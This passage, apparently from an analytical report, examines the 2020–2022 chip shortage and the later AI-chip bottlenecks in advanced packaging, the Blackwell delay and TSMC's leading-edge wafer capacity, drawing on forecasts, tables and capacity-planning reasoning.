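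Low stocks made such accidents more damaging. The Department of Commerce noted that a chip plant abroad might close for two or three weeks, while an American factory that depended on it held only three to five days' stock. A buyer with 40 days' stock, the 2019 level, could have kept producing throughout the closure. US car output had already begun to fall in November 2020, so the freeze and the fire did not start the shortage.

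Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 threatened the supply of neon, which chipmakers use in the lasers of lithography tools. Ukraine was the world's largest producer of highly refined neon, according to the Chicago Fed. Yet Susquehanna's average lead time began to fall that June, so any loss of neon was too small to stop the market from easing. It may still have raised costs and encouraged chipmakers to hold larger stocks of the gas.

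### Four causes, unequally measured

Real demand for chips did grow. *Bottlenecks* (Rees and Rungcharoenkitkul, 2021), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), shows that chip exports from Taiwan and South Korea were far above their 2019 level. *Online annex for Bulletin on "Global supply chain disruptions"* (Igan, Rungcharoenkitkul and Takahashi), also from the BIS, concludes that the shortage was "not so much an aggregate phenomenon" as a mismatch. Total sales rose steadily, but makers of computers and home-office equipment crowded out carmakers.

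Carmakers needed older chips that met safety standards and could rarely replace them with newer ones, which were easier to find, although Tesla rewrote some of its software to use whatever chips were available. The average number of chips in a vehicle also doubled between 2017 and 2021, so building as many cars as in 2019 would have taken more chips than it did then.

Lost output is harder to isolate, because a surge in demand and a factory closure both raise prices. But a closure reduces production, while a surge in demand raises it as far as capacity allows. *Supply Bottlenecks* (Celasun, Hansen and colleagues, 2022), an IMF working paper, uses this difference in a statistical model of output and producer prices. It estimates that manufacturing output in the euro area would have been about 6% higher in 2021 without supply bottlenecks. Shutdowns explain at most 40% of the supply shocks worldwide.

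These estimates cover all manufacturing, so they give only a rough idea of the chip industry. The method also uses only prices and production, which a duplicate order raises just as a real one does, so it would count both as demand. Celasun and colleagues acknowledge that part of the strength in new orders may have come from hoarding.

The shortage lasted longest for carmakers because chipmakers had underinvested in mature processes. About 95% of the chips in an average gasoline car come from these processes, according to an estimate that the Chicago Fed cites. Analysts put growth in that capacity at 2% a year, compared with more than 10% for the whole industry. The low prices of these chips make it hard to recover the cost of a new fab. Even before 2020, chipmakers had trouble buying equipment for mature processes.

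Sales of automotive chips grew 23.7% in 2023, to $42.2 billion, while total chip sales fell 8.2%, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year* (2024). Sales of microcontrollers rose 11.4%. If double ordering had caused most of the shortage of automotive chips, their sales should have fallen with the rest of the market once buyers canceled. This is a rough test, and some of the growth may have come from carmakers rebuilding their stocks rather than from final demand, but the shortage looks mostly real.

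The evidence on double ordering conflicts. Ulrich and colleagues report that buyers inflated their orders, and the BIS economists hold that hoarding made the shortage worse, but neither group measured by how much. investingLive (2022) reported that the Commerce Department had found no evidence of hoarding. That finding is weaker evidence against double ordering than it sounds, because a buyer who places the same order with three suppliers has no extra chips until the suppliers deliver, and the department's survey concentrated on products that hardly anyone could get.

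*Was the 2021 chip shortage real?*, by Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, gives the only number for the size of the excess. It compares chip sales with world GDP. The ratio rose from 2019 to a peak in 2021 and was on course to return to its old level in 2023. Sales above that level made up 22% of all chip sales from 2020 to 2022, or about $345 billion based on the industry's published totals. Chipmakers raised production by a third between 2019 and 2022, and inventories at the start of 2023 were about a quarter above a healthy level.

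The 22% is closer to an upper limit on double ordering than to an estimate of it, because it also includes price increases and laptops that people bought and used. Some people bought those laptops earlier than they otherwise would have, which would have reduced sales in 2023 even if nobody had ordered twice.

Ulrich and colleagues argue that the industry still has no way to observe final customers' demand separately from the stocks that companies add along the way. They propose a monthly survey that encrypts each company's answers, so that a buyer could report its real needs without losing its place in the queue. Without such data, nobody can calculate how much each cause contributed to the shortage. Most plausibly, real demand started it, a lack of capacity for older manufacturing processes prolonged it for carmakers, and accidents made it worse for months at a time. Over-ordering probably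 added most to the surplus in computers, phones and memory.

### The surplus and the forecasts

Demand for phones and personal computers weakened in 2022. Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Shrank in August, But Some Shortages Drag On* (2022) reported that by September, analysts at Susquehanna were pointing to over-ordering and growing inventories. Transport Topics' *Chip Delivery Times Shrink in Sign That Supply Crunch Is Easing* reported that in October the processor maker AMD missed its sales projection by more than $1 billion, and that chipmakers had begun to worry about having too many chips. Bae quotes an industry official who said the warehouses of PC and phone companies were full of semiconductors.

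Quoted lead times still indicated a severe shortage months after the surplus had begun. The average was about 24 weeks in December 2022, against 10 to 15 before the pandemic, according to SemiMedia's *Chip lead times were significantly shortened in December 2022* (2023). Actual waits may have been shorter. SemiMedia's *Chip lead times continue to shorten* (2023) explains that distributors did not want to quote shorter times because customers might then cancel their orders.

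World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an organization of chipmakers that pools their sales data, publishes forecasts that its members make together. The table compares these forecasts with the outcomes, in billions of dollars. Figures marked with a tilde are calculated from the published growth rates.

| Forecast made in | Sales in 2021 | Sales in 2022 | Sales in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | ~470 | | |
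| June 2021 | 527 | 573 | |
| November 2021 | 553 | ~600 | |
| June 2022 | | 646 | 680 |
| August 2022 | | 633 | ~660 |
| November 2022 | | 580 | ~555 |
| June 2023 | | | 515 |
| Outcome | 556 | 574 | 527 |

The first forecasts were too low. WSTS (2020) expected growth of 8.4% in 2021, but sales grew 26.2%. In June 2021, WSTS (2021) forecast the 2022 total almost exactly, but only because its underestimate of growth in 2021 offset its overestimate for 2022. By November, its forecasts reflected the boom, which it expected to continue at a slower pace.

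Forecasts were most optimistic when lead times were longest. WSTS members made their highest forecast in May 2022, the month of Susquehanna's record lead time, and WSTS (2022) published it in June. Its figure for 2023 was 29% too high. In August, WSTS's *The Worldwide Semiconductor Market is expected to increase 13.9 percent in 2022* (2022) still predicted growth of 4.6% for 2023. The forecast did not turn negative until November, as the European Semiconductor Industry Association's *The worldwide semiconductor market is expected to grow by 4.4% in 2022* (2022) reported. WSTS (2023) then slightly overestimated the decline.

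Independent analysts did no better. In April 2022 the research firm Gartner (2022) raised its forecast of that year's chip sales by $37 billion, to $676 billion. Later figures from Gartner (2023) imply that actual sales were about $600 billion. Chipmakers and analysts both judge demand by orders, and in early 2022 customers had ordered many chips that they would soon not want.

Memory accounted for 63% of the shortfall against the June 2022 forecast, although it made up 28% of chip sales in 2021. WSTS members expected memory sales of $188.9 billion in 2023, but actual sales were $92.3 billion. Sales of logic chips, the category that includes processors, were only 11% below forecast.

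Falling prices caused much of the drop in memory revenue. The research firm TrendForce expected DRAM, the working memory of computers, to become 13 to 18% cheaper in the last quarter of 2022 alone, and NAND, which stores files, 15 to 20% cheaper. Micron's chief executive called the oversupply "unprecedented". SK Hynix and the Japanese company Kioxia started fewer wafers, and many memory makers cut planned investment, less than three years before the memory shortage that began in 2025. Because prices fell so far, the number of memory chips sold must have fallen much less than revenue. A forecaster who inferred hardware quantities from dollar sales would have greatly overstated the fall in units sold.

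Trend extrapolation would also have failed badly. Chip sales grew by 16% a year from 2019 to 2021. Extending that rate for two more years gives about $750 billion for 2023, 42% above the actual figure. From 2019 to 2023, sales grew by only about 6% a year. The apparent rise in the growth rate in 2021 was largely extra variance.

Forecasts of when the shortage would end were no more reliable. In July 2021 the Cleveland Fed's *Semiconductor Shortages and Vehicle Production and Prices* gave a best guess that the shortage would affect new car prices for six to nine months, but average chip lead times rose until May 2022. Experts whom Celasun and colleagues consulted in late 2021 expected carmakers' problems to be largely over by mid-2022. In October 2022 most industry forecasters told carmakers to expect more normal supply in late 2024, while memory makers were already cutting production. Rees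 and Rungcharoenkitkul had warned in November 2021 that the shortage might end faster than people feared, since hoarding would unwind once supply improved, and they were right about phones and computers.

### Nvidia's write-downs before the AI boom

In 2022 Nvidia had a surplus and a shortage at the same time. In August it announced charges of about $1.32 billion, mainly for inventory, because it expected to sell less than it had planned (Nvidia, 2022). Its gaming revenue had fallen 44% in one quarter, to $2.04 billion, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2022). Data-center revenue, which includes AI chips, had risen 61% in a year to a record $3.81 billion, and would have been higher without supply problems.

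Nvidia's charges kept growing, and for the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 it recorded $2.17 billion for excess inventory and purchase obligations. The obligations matter because a chip designer has to commit to suppliers long before it knows what it will sell, so commitments that secured supply in 2021 led to losses when demand fell.

Then demand for AI chips surged. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 Nvidia (2023) announced that it was "significantly increasing" supply of its data-center products. In the quarter that ended in October 2023, Nvidia's data-center revenue was $14.51 billion, nearly four times the figure for the quarter in which it took the first charges.

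Most of the surplus chips that Nvidia wrote off would have been useless to AI companies building large clusters a year later, because gaming cards use different dies and cheaper memory than an H100 and do not need its advanced packaging. The losses may have made Nvidia more cautious about ordering in late 2022, but its public statements do not establish this. Nvidia had better information than almost anyone about demand for its own chips, yet it misjudged that demand badly in both directions within about a year.

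### How far the comparison with AI holds

Unlike most of the chips that were short in 2021, AI chips are made with the newest processes and sell at high margins, which gives suppliers a strong reason to expand. A company bidding for AI chips today is more like the electronics makers that took over spare capacity in 2020 than the carmakers that lost it. AI had little influence on the wider chip market. Gartner said in December 2023 that strong demand for AI chips would not prevent a double-digit fall in the industry's revenue.

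A shortage of cheap chips can delay the production of expensive ones. The Chicago Fed reported in 2022 that makers of chip-production equipment could not get all the chips they needed for their machines. A shortage of chips made on older processes could therefore delay new fabs, including leading-edge ones. Every AI server also contains power-management chips and other ordinary parts, so a shortage of these could delay servers too.

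Training compute kept growing throughout the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, took 3.1×10²³ operations to train, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1×10²⁵. That is a 67-fold increase, or about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fivefold annual trend for frontier language models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when average lead times were less than a week shorter than at their peak.

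Growth was less even within the period. Google's PaLM, the largest known model in April 2022, took about 2.5×10²⁴ operations to train, so the record for training compute had grown only about threefold a year since GPT-3. GPT-4, released less than a year later, used more than eight times as much compute as PaLM. The shortage might have delayed some large runs, but with so few models, the uneven growth could equally reflect when Google and OpenAI chose to train and publish.

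Nvidia's data-center sales are a more direct measure of deliveries than the size of training runs, because a developer can also enlarge a run with chips it already has. In mid-2022 those sales were growing fast, but customers would have bought more. However, revenue also reflects prices and includes products other than AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly AI chip sales start only in 2022, so they do not show whether deliveries fell behind their trend in the first two years of the shortage.

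## Advanced packaging and the shortage of AI chips from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, while most chipmakers had a surplus, buyers of AI chips waited up to a year for deliveries. On an earnings call that July, TSMC (2023) told investors it expected revenue to fall by about 10% that year because almost every market except AI was weak. TSMC could easily make enough processor dies for AI but could not package them fast enough.

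### Why a small process limited AI chips

A processor and its memory exchange data over thousands of connections, too many for an ordinary circuit board. CoWoS places the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. In the older version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. TSMC makes many interposers on one 300 mm wafer, mounts processor dies and memory stacks on them, and cuts the wafer into packages. Analysts therefore measure CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. These wafers are separate from the ones that carry the processors' transistors.

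Few products needed TSMC's CoWoS packaging before ChatGPT, and even in mid-2023 AI server processors brought in only about 6% of the company's revenue. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, blamed the shortage on a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC* that the company was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs.

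Other packaging companies, such as ASE and Amkor, offered similar processes, but Shilov cites analysts who thought these companies had little reason to expand. A mistake on a package with several dies and eight memory stacks can ruin parts worth thousands of dollars, rather than the single chip lost in ordinary packaging, and packaging companies earn too little on the work to cover many such losses.

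CoWoS packaging costs little compared with the chips that depend on it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together spent $4.0 billion on it in 2024. Nvidia alone earned $102.3 billion from AI computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). A forecaster who looked only at the largest costs in the supply chain would have missed the bottleneck.

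### How long buyers waited for H100s

Waits for Nvidia's H100 were longest in late 2023. Dell's Taiwanese branch quoted about 40 weeks at the end of that year, and some competitors quoted up to 52, according to TrendForce's *Dell Taiwan Highlights Significant Improvement in GPU Supply Times* (2024). By April 2024, Dell's wait had fallen to 8 to 12 weeks. Smaller server makers waited longer, with their waits falling from 52 weeks to between 16 and 20, according to DIGITIMES's *Explosive growth for ASRock in 3Q24, as H100 deliveries finally arrive*.

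Added packaging capacity cannot fully explain how fast Dell's waits fell. Suppose Nvidia had 40 weeks of output on order at the end of 2023, and output then rose steadily by 40% over 14 weeks, roughly in line with CoWoS capacity. In those 14 weeks, Nvidia would have shipped what would have taken about 17 weeks at the old rate, leaving a backlog of 23 weeks at that rate. A ten-week wait at the new rate corresponds to a backlog of only 14 weeks at the old one. Nine weeks' worth of orders would therefore have disappeared, even if nobody had placed a new one.

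Buyers may have canceled some of those orders. Dell's wait may also have overstated the total backlog. If Nvidia supplied the largest cloud companies first, the wait for a server maker near the back of the queue would have dropped sharply once those companies had received their chips.

There is some direct evidence that companies bought more than they needed. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) cites reports that companies with large stocks of H100s had begun to resell them by February 2024. The reported reasons were that scarcity had eased, the chips were expensive to maintain, and cloud companies were making it easier to rent computing power for short periods. Companies could have resold chips for these reasons without having double-ordered, since a company can sincerely want 1,000 chips in 2023 and prefer to rent in 2024. The reports also don't include the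 number of chips resold.

The AI chip market did not collapse as the PC and memory chip markets did in 2022. Early in 2024 Tom's Hardware warned that Nvidia's revenue would probably decline once it had worked through its backlog and had only new customers' orders to fill. Instead, Nvidia reported a 15% rise in total revenue for the quarter that ended in July. H100 prices did fall. You et al. assume an average of $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and cite an estimate of $20,000 to $23,000 by September 2024. Over-ordering probably lengthened the queue in 2023, but real demand was growing fast enough to absorb the chips.

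### Why packaging could expand quickly

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from industry analysts, as cited by Epoch AI. Growth is measured between the midpoints of the ranges.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (projected) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4-fold |

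Advanced packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years. In about that time, a chipmaker can usually upgrade a fab but not build one. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021, but in July 2023 it postponed production there to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment.

Packaging is easier to expand than chip fabrication because the wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the transistors in a processor. Packaging lines need fewer steps and no EUV tools, so TSMC could fit them into buildings it already had. In mid-2023 it was upgrading existing plants to add 1,000 to 2,000 wafers a month, according to TechPowerUp. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) reported that TSMC also installed more equipment at its Taichung plant and had just opened a packaging plant in Zhunan. It later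 refitted a factory that had belonged to the display maker Innolux, according to DIGITIMES.

New packaging plants can also take years to open. In 2023 TSMC announced one that would cost nearly $2.9 billion, and Shilov reports a rumored opening date of 2027. The fast expansion therefore depended partly on having suitable buildings when demand surged. A forecaster who assumes TSMC can always double its packaging capacity in a year is also assuming that it will keep finding such buildings.

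Growth in wafers per month also overstates growth in the number of chips, because packages are getting bigger and fewer fit on each wafer. Nvidia's latest generation, Rubin, joins two large dies and eight memory stacks. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a TSMC prediction that the number of computing transistors in a package will grow 48-fold from 2024 to 2029. Commentators again described packaging as a bottleneck in 2026.

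### Forecasts of capacity against the outcome

Early forecasts were too low and later ones too high, much like forecasts of chip sales during the previous shortage. The table uses Epoch AI's capacity figures as the outcome.

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | July 2023 | Capacity doubles in 2024 | About 2.6-fold growth during 2024 |
| TSMC | July 2023 | Shortage eases toward the end of 2024 | Lines nearly full until early 2025 |
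| TSMC's chairman | September 2023 | Shortage eases in a year and a half | Use fell in the second quarter of 2025 |
| Trade press | 2023 | Close to 30,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2024 | About 26,000 in mid-2024, by interpolation |
| Trade press | October 2024 | 80,000 a month in 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| Trade press | October 2024 | 140,000–150,000 a month by 2026 | 90,000–110,000 projected |

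TechPowerUp based its 2023 press forecast on the machines that TSMC had ordered from equipment makers, and those orders were a fairly good guide to the next year. The forecasts it reported in October 2024 covered a later period and were less accurate. Analysts had expected 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month in 2026 and raised that figure after AI companies pressed for more, but the original forecast now looks more accurate.

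TSMC may have slowed its expansion because it distrusted customers' orders, or because more packaging capacity would have been useless without more memory, which was in very short supply by late 2025. Public data can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a forecast based on what customers were asking for in late 2024 would have overestimated packaging capacity at the end of 2026 by about 45%.

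Liu accurately forecast when the packaging shortage would end, but his date was a year too late as a forecast of when customers' waits for an H100 would shorten. Nvidia and others used the new packaging lines for newer chips, so the lines stayed full after the H100 became easy to buy.

### How much of each component AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that the chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced logic dies (processor dies made at 3 to 5 nm). It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

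The calculation starts from the number of chips each company sold, which Epoch AI mostly infers from revenue and estimated prices. It adds chips that were finished or under way but not yet sold, and moves each chip back in time to when TSMC would have packaged it. The CoWoS wafers that a type of chip used are then

$$\text{wafers} = \frac{\text{chips}}{\text{packages per wafer} \times \text{packaging yield}}.$$

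For example, if 16 packages fit on a wafer and 95% of them work, 100,000 chips take about 6,600 wafers. Similar calculations give the number of processor wafers and the value of the memory. Epoch AI estimates the supply of CoWoS by drawing a straight line between year-end figures, and the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by wafer prices. For memory, it uses suppliers' estimates of the size of the market. It runs the model thousands of times with different plausible inputs to get a range for each share.

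A later version, with quarterly figures and revised assumptions, lowered AI's estimated shares for 2025 to about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of memory and 10% of logic. The revisions are small compared with the gap between logic and the other two components. Even if the logic estimate were wrong by a factor of two, AI would have used less than a quarter of the logic supply.

The quarterly figures suggest that packaging stopped being the tightest limit after the first quarter of 2025. The four companies used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. These shares are sensitive to the capacity estimate. Using the high end of analysts' range for capacity at the end of 2024 would lower a share of 99% to roughly 93%, and using the low end would raise it above 100%, which is impossible. Epoch AI considers the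 annual totals more reliable. Some of the remaining capacity may also have been used by companies that the study does not track.

Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. J.P. Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. For Google's chips, J.P. Morgan estimated 70,000 wafers and Epoch AI 51,000, though the bank may have included chips that Google's supplier Broadcom made for others. Some of the agreement is not fully independent, because the website SemiWiki is a source for both the capacity figures and some of the shares that Epoch AI uses as a check.

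AI chips are the main use of CoWoS, so they would account for most of its output even if half the packaging lines stood idle. The evidence of a shortage therefore comes from TSMC's statements and customers' waits, not from AI's high share. AI's share of a supply is more useful for measuring headroom, the part that AI does not yet use and could still take over. In 2025 AI companies had almost no headroom in packaging, so they could get more capacity only as fast as TSMC built it. In logic, they could outbid phone and PC makers for existing capacity, at least until AI's share grew much larger.

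### The Blackwell delay

In 2024, a fault in one Nvidia product held back the supply of AI chips, even though TSMC was adding packaging capacity at a record rate. The fault affected the global total because Nvidia used about 53% of all CoWoS capacity that year.

Blackwell succeeded the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A Blackwell package holds eight memory stacks and two processor dies, each nearly as large as a lithography tool can print, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). Large silicon interposers are brittle and expensive, so Nvidia switched to CoWoS-L, a newer process that uses an organic interposer with small silicon bridges embedded where the dies need the densest connections.

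Nvidia's Blackwell chips worked, but too few of them came out usable. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) gives two reasons. The silicon, the organic layer and the substrate expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can warp the package, and the bridges between the two processor dies need very precise placement. The article also relays rumors that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the top layers of wiring on the die. Nvidia confirmed only that it had changed a mask to improve yield. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later called the flaw "100% Nvidia's fault", as Shibu (2024) reported in *‘100% Nvidia’s Fault’*.

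TSMC also had too much capacity for CoWoS-S and too little for CoWoS-L, a mismatch that a single figure for total capacity doesn't show. Most of its lines were for CoWoS-S, and it had to convert some of them while opening a new plant for CoWoS-L. Patel and colleagues expected the conversion to make output "very lumpy". According to Epoch AI, the industry was still reporting a build-up of CoWoS-S inventory and a tight supply of CoWoS-L in mid-2025.

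The length of the Blackwell delay depends on how it is measured. *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) summarized the first reports, which came out in August 2024. According to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*, servers with 72 Blackwell chips were due in early November, slipped to January and then moved forward to early December, a net delay of about a month. But analysts told Fortune (2024) that the release was at least a quarter late, and Patel and colleagues expected a larger effect on volumes than on the date of the first shipment. Reports of overheating server racks followed in November.

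Blackwell's delay hardly shows in Nvidia's revenue because the company filled the gap by selling more Hopper chips. In the quarter that ended in October 2024, Nvidia shipped only 13,000 Blackwell samples, yet its data-center revenue rose 17% to $30.8 billion, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Data-center revenue rose another 16% in the next quarter, to $35.6 billion (Nvidia, 2025). Blackwell contributed $11.0 billion of that, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q4, outlook eases AI infrastructure spending fears for now*. One quarter later, it made up nearly 70% of Nvidia's AI computing revenue.

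The effect on compute was larger, because a dollar spent on Hopper buys less compute than a dollar spent on Blackwell. At the prices that You et al. assume, $11.0 billion buys about 300,000 Blackwell chips. Each has roughly 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so together they equal about 740,000 H100s. The same money buys about 390,000 Hopper chips. If the fault delayed that quarter's Blackwell sales by three months and Hopper took their place, the world had about 350,000 fewer H100-equivalents for a quarter.

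This is probably an upper estimate of the shortfall from a three-month delay. A Blackwell package takes up more of a CoWoS wafer than a Hopper package, so with packaging lines nearly full, Nvidia could not have replaced every Hopper chip with a Blackwell. Even at the upper estimate, the shortfall was only about 5% of the AI compute that companies had bought by the end of 2024.

Export rules had an effect of similar size without any fault in production, because finished chips that had used scarce packaging and memory sat unused. Epoch AI estimates that US restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a slower Hopper chip for the Chinese market. At the end of 2025 Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s, most likely for sale to China once exports were approved. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so that stock alone equaled about 700,000 H100s, twice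 the estimated shortfall from the Blackwell delay.

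## Leading-edge wafers from TSMC

In 2025, AI chips used about 12% of advanced logic dies, so AI companies could still get plenty of wafers from TSMC by outbidding its other customers. By January 2026, cloud companies were telling TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, that its silicon was their bottleneck, Wei said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A new leading-edge fab takes two to three years to build, so TSMC could not expand wafer production as fast as it had expanded packaging.

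### How TSMC took the lead

*Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes much of TSMC's lead to Apple. Around 2010 Apple wanted to stop depending on Samsung, which made the iPhone's processors but also sold competing phones. Intel's chief executive turned Apple down because he thought the volume would not justify the low margins. TSMC accepted, and in 2013 it committed $10 billion to factories that Apple had promised to fill.

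Apple then bought chips for about 200 million iPhones a year. Its orders paid for each new manufacturing process and gave TSMC practice in raising yields. By the 3 nm generation, TSMC's yield was above 80% and Samsung's was 30 to 40%. At those yields, a customer would need at least twice as many wafers from Samsung to get the same number of working chips.

Customers can't switch foundries quickly either. Wei estimates that a chip designer needs two or three years to learn to use a new process fully, and another year or two to reach high volume. Samsung and Intel have recently won some business from customers who could not get enough wafers, but they can't relieve a shortage within a year.

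Apple was also an unusually predictable customer. TSMC knew Apple's orders three years in advance, about as long as it takes to build a fab. AI companies have given TSMC much less warning.

### What TSMC spent and why it was cautious

TSMC's capital spending roughly doubled during the chip shortage, then leveled off, and did not rise sharply again until 2025. The figures for 2023 and earlier come from subtracting published multi-year totals.

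| Period | Capital spending per year, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | ~16 |
| 2021–2022 | ~33 |
| 2023 | ~30 |
| 2024 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 40.9 |
| 2026 (planned) | 60–64 |

TSMC kept investing through the downturn, spending about $96 billion of the $100 billion three-year plan it had announced in 2021. But it kept spending flat in 2023 and 2024, while sales of AI chips were roughly tripling every year. Because of the building lag, spending in those two years largely determined how many wafers it could make in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), another SemiAnalysis study, concludes that TSMC was "caught flat-footed".

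This was harder to see at the time. In 2023, TSMC's revenue was falling, and packaging limited the supply of AI chips far more than wafers did. Even in January 2026, when asked whether AI demand was real, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, replied, "I'm also very nervous about it". He said that investing $52 billion to $56 billion carelessly would be a disaster for the company. He had spent three or four months asking cloud companies what they earned from AI, and had checked their finances.

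A standard model of capacity planning shows when such caution pays. A supplier chooses its capacity $K$ before it knows demand $D$. Each unit of unmet demand costs it $c_u$, and each unit of idle capacity costs it $c_o$. The most profitable capacity $K^*$ satisfies

$$P(D \le K^*) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}.$$

If idle capacity and unmet demand cost the supplier the same amount, it builds for the median demand forecast. If idle capacity costs three times as much, it builds for the 25th percentile, and demand exceeds capacity three times out of four. Cohen and colleagues inferred the same three-to-one ratio for an equipment supplier weighing the cost of unsold machines against that of late deliveries.

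TSMC has not published its costs. Its high margins make a lost order expensive, which is a reason to build more capacity. But a customer with no other supplier will usually wait, so a shortage costs TSMC less than it would cost a company with strong rivals. Competition may now be changing this calculation. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei said the company did not want to leave any business to others, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language article that includes a transcript.

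TSMC repeatedly raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth, which was close to 30% in January. In July it expected slightly more than 40% and raised planned capital spending to $60–64 billion, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wei attributed part of the extra spending to higher tool prices. In October it raised its growth forecast to 44% but left the spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

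Revenue growth greatly overstates growth in wafer volume. An analyst on the January call estimated that TSMC's average price per wafer rose about 20% in both 2024 and 2025, partly because customers were moving to more expensive processes. If the same happened in 2026, revenue growth of 44% would mean only about 20% more wafers. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to a report on the October call (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*).

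The company now plans to expand much faster at the leading edge. It had nearly 20 factories under construction in October 2026, including packaging plants. On that call it gave these dates for volume production:

| Site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | Began in late 2025; yearly capacity to more than double in 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm | First half of 2027 |
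| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab | 3 nm | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |

The plan for another Tainan fab was new in October. Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, read it as a sign of confidence that demand would last for years. It also departs from TSMC's usual practice of adding no more capacity to a process once it has reached its original target.

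In January Wei said the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with most of the effect coming in 2028 and 2029. Until then TSMC can convert 5 nm tools to 3 nm production and get more wafers from existing lines. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC itself expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. A forecaster can therefore estimate leading-edge output for the next two years fairly well from fabs that exist or are nearly finished, even if demand is hard to predict.

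### How Nvidia got wafers that Google wanted

When wafers are short, TSMC discusses each customer's needs and decides how to divide its wafers among different types of processor, rather than letting price settle it. Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it.

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that in 2025 and 2026 Nvidia told TSMC early how many wafers it would need and signed orders it could not cancel. He says TSMC checked with memory and circuit board makers that Nvidia would have enough of the other parts. Google and Amazon committed later, and delays to some of their own chips made their needs less certain.

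Over about six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, Google raised its orders for TPUs several times. The increase was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC. Much of it was for Anthropic, which had agreed to take about a million TPUv7s. Soon afterwards, use of Google's own AI products surged and Google asked for more. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps find 5 to 10% more for 2026, but would mainly work on 2027.

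Patel bases this on data about wafer orders and data centers, but he calls part of it "the narrative I've spun myself". He inferred the motives, including that Anthropic understood before Google did how scarce compute would become, and he paraphrases TSMC's reply. Google's supply of TPUs still grew quickly in 2026, as Broadcom's shipments showed, but Google got fewer TPUs than it wanted and filled some of its data centers with Nvidia chips instead.

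TSMC's allocation of wafers among customers can greatly change one developer's compute even if total wafer output stays the same. Suppose TSMC makes 100 wafers, of which Nvidia gets 70 and Google 10. Moving five wafers from Nvidia to Google increases Google's supply by 50% and reduces Nvidia's by 7%. World compute changes only if the two companies' chips differ in performance per wafer.

The Anthropic deal had a similar effect one step further down the supply chain. A million TPUv7s amount to more than a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The world total is the same whether Google keeps those chips or supplies them to Anthropic, but the allocation could strongly affect which company trains the biggest model. A forecast of one developer's compute therefore needs a wider margin of error than a forecast of the total.

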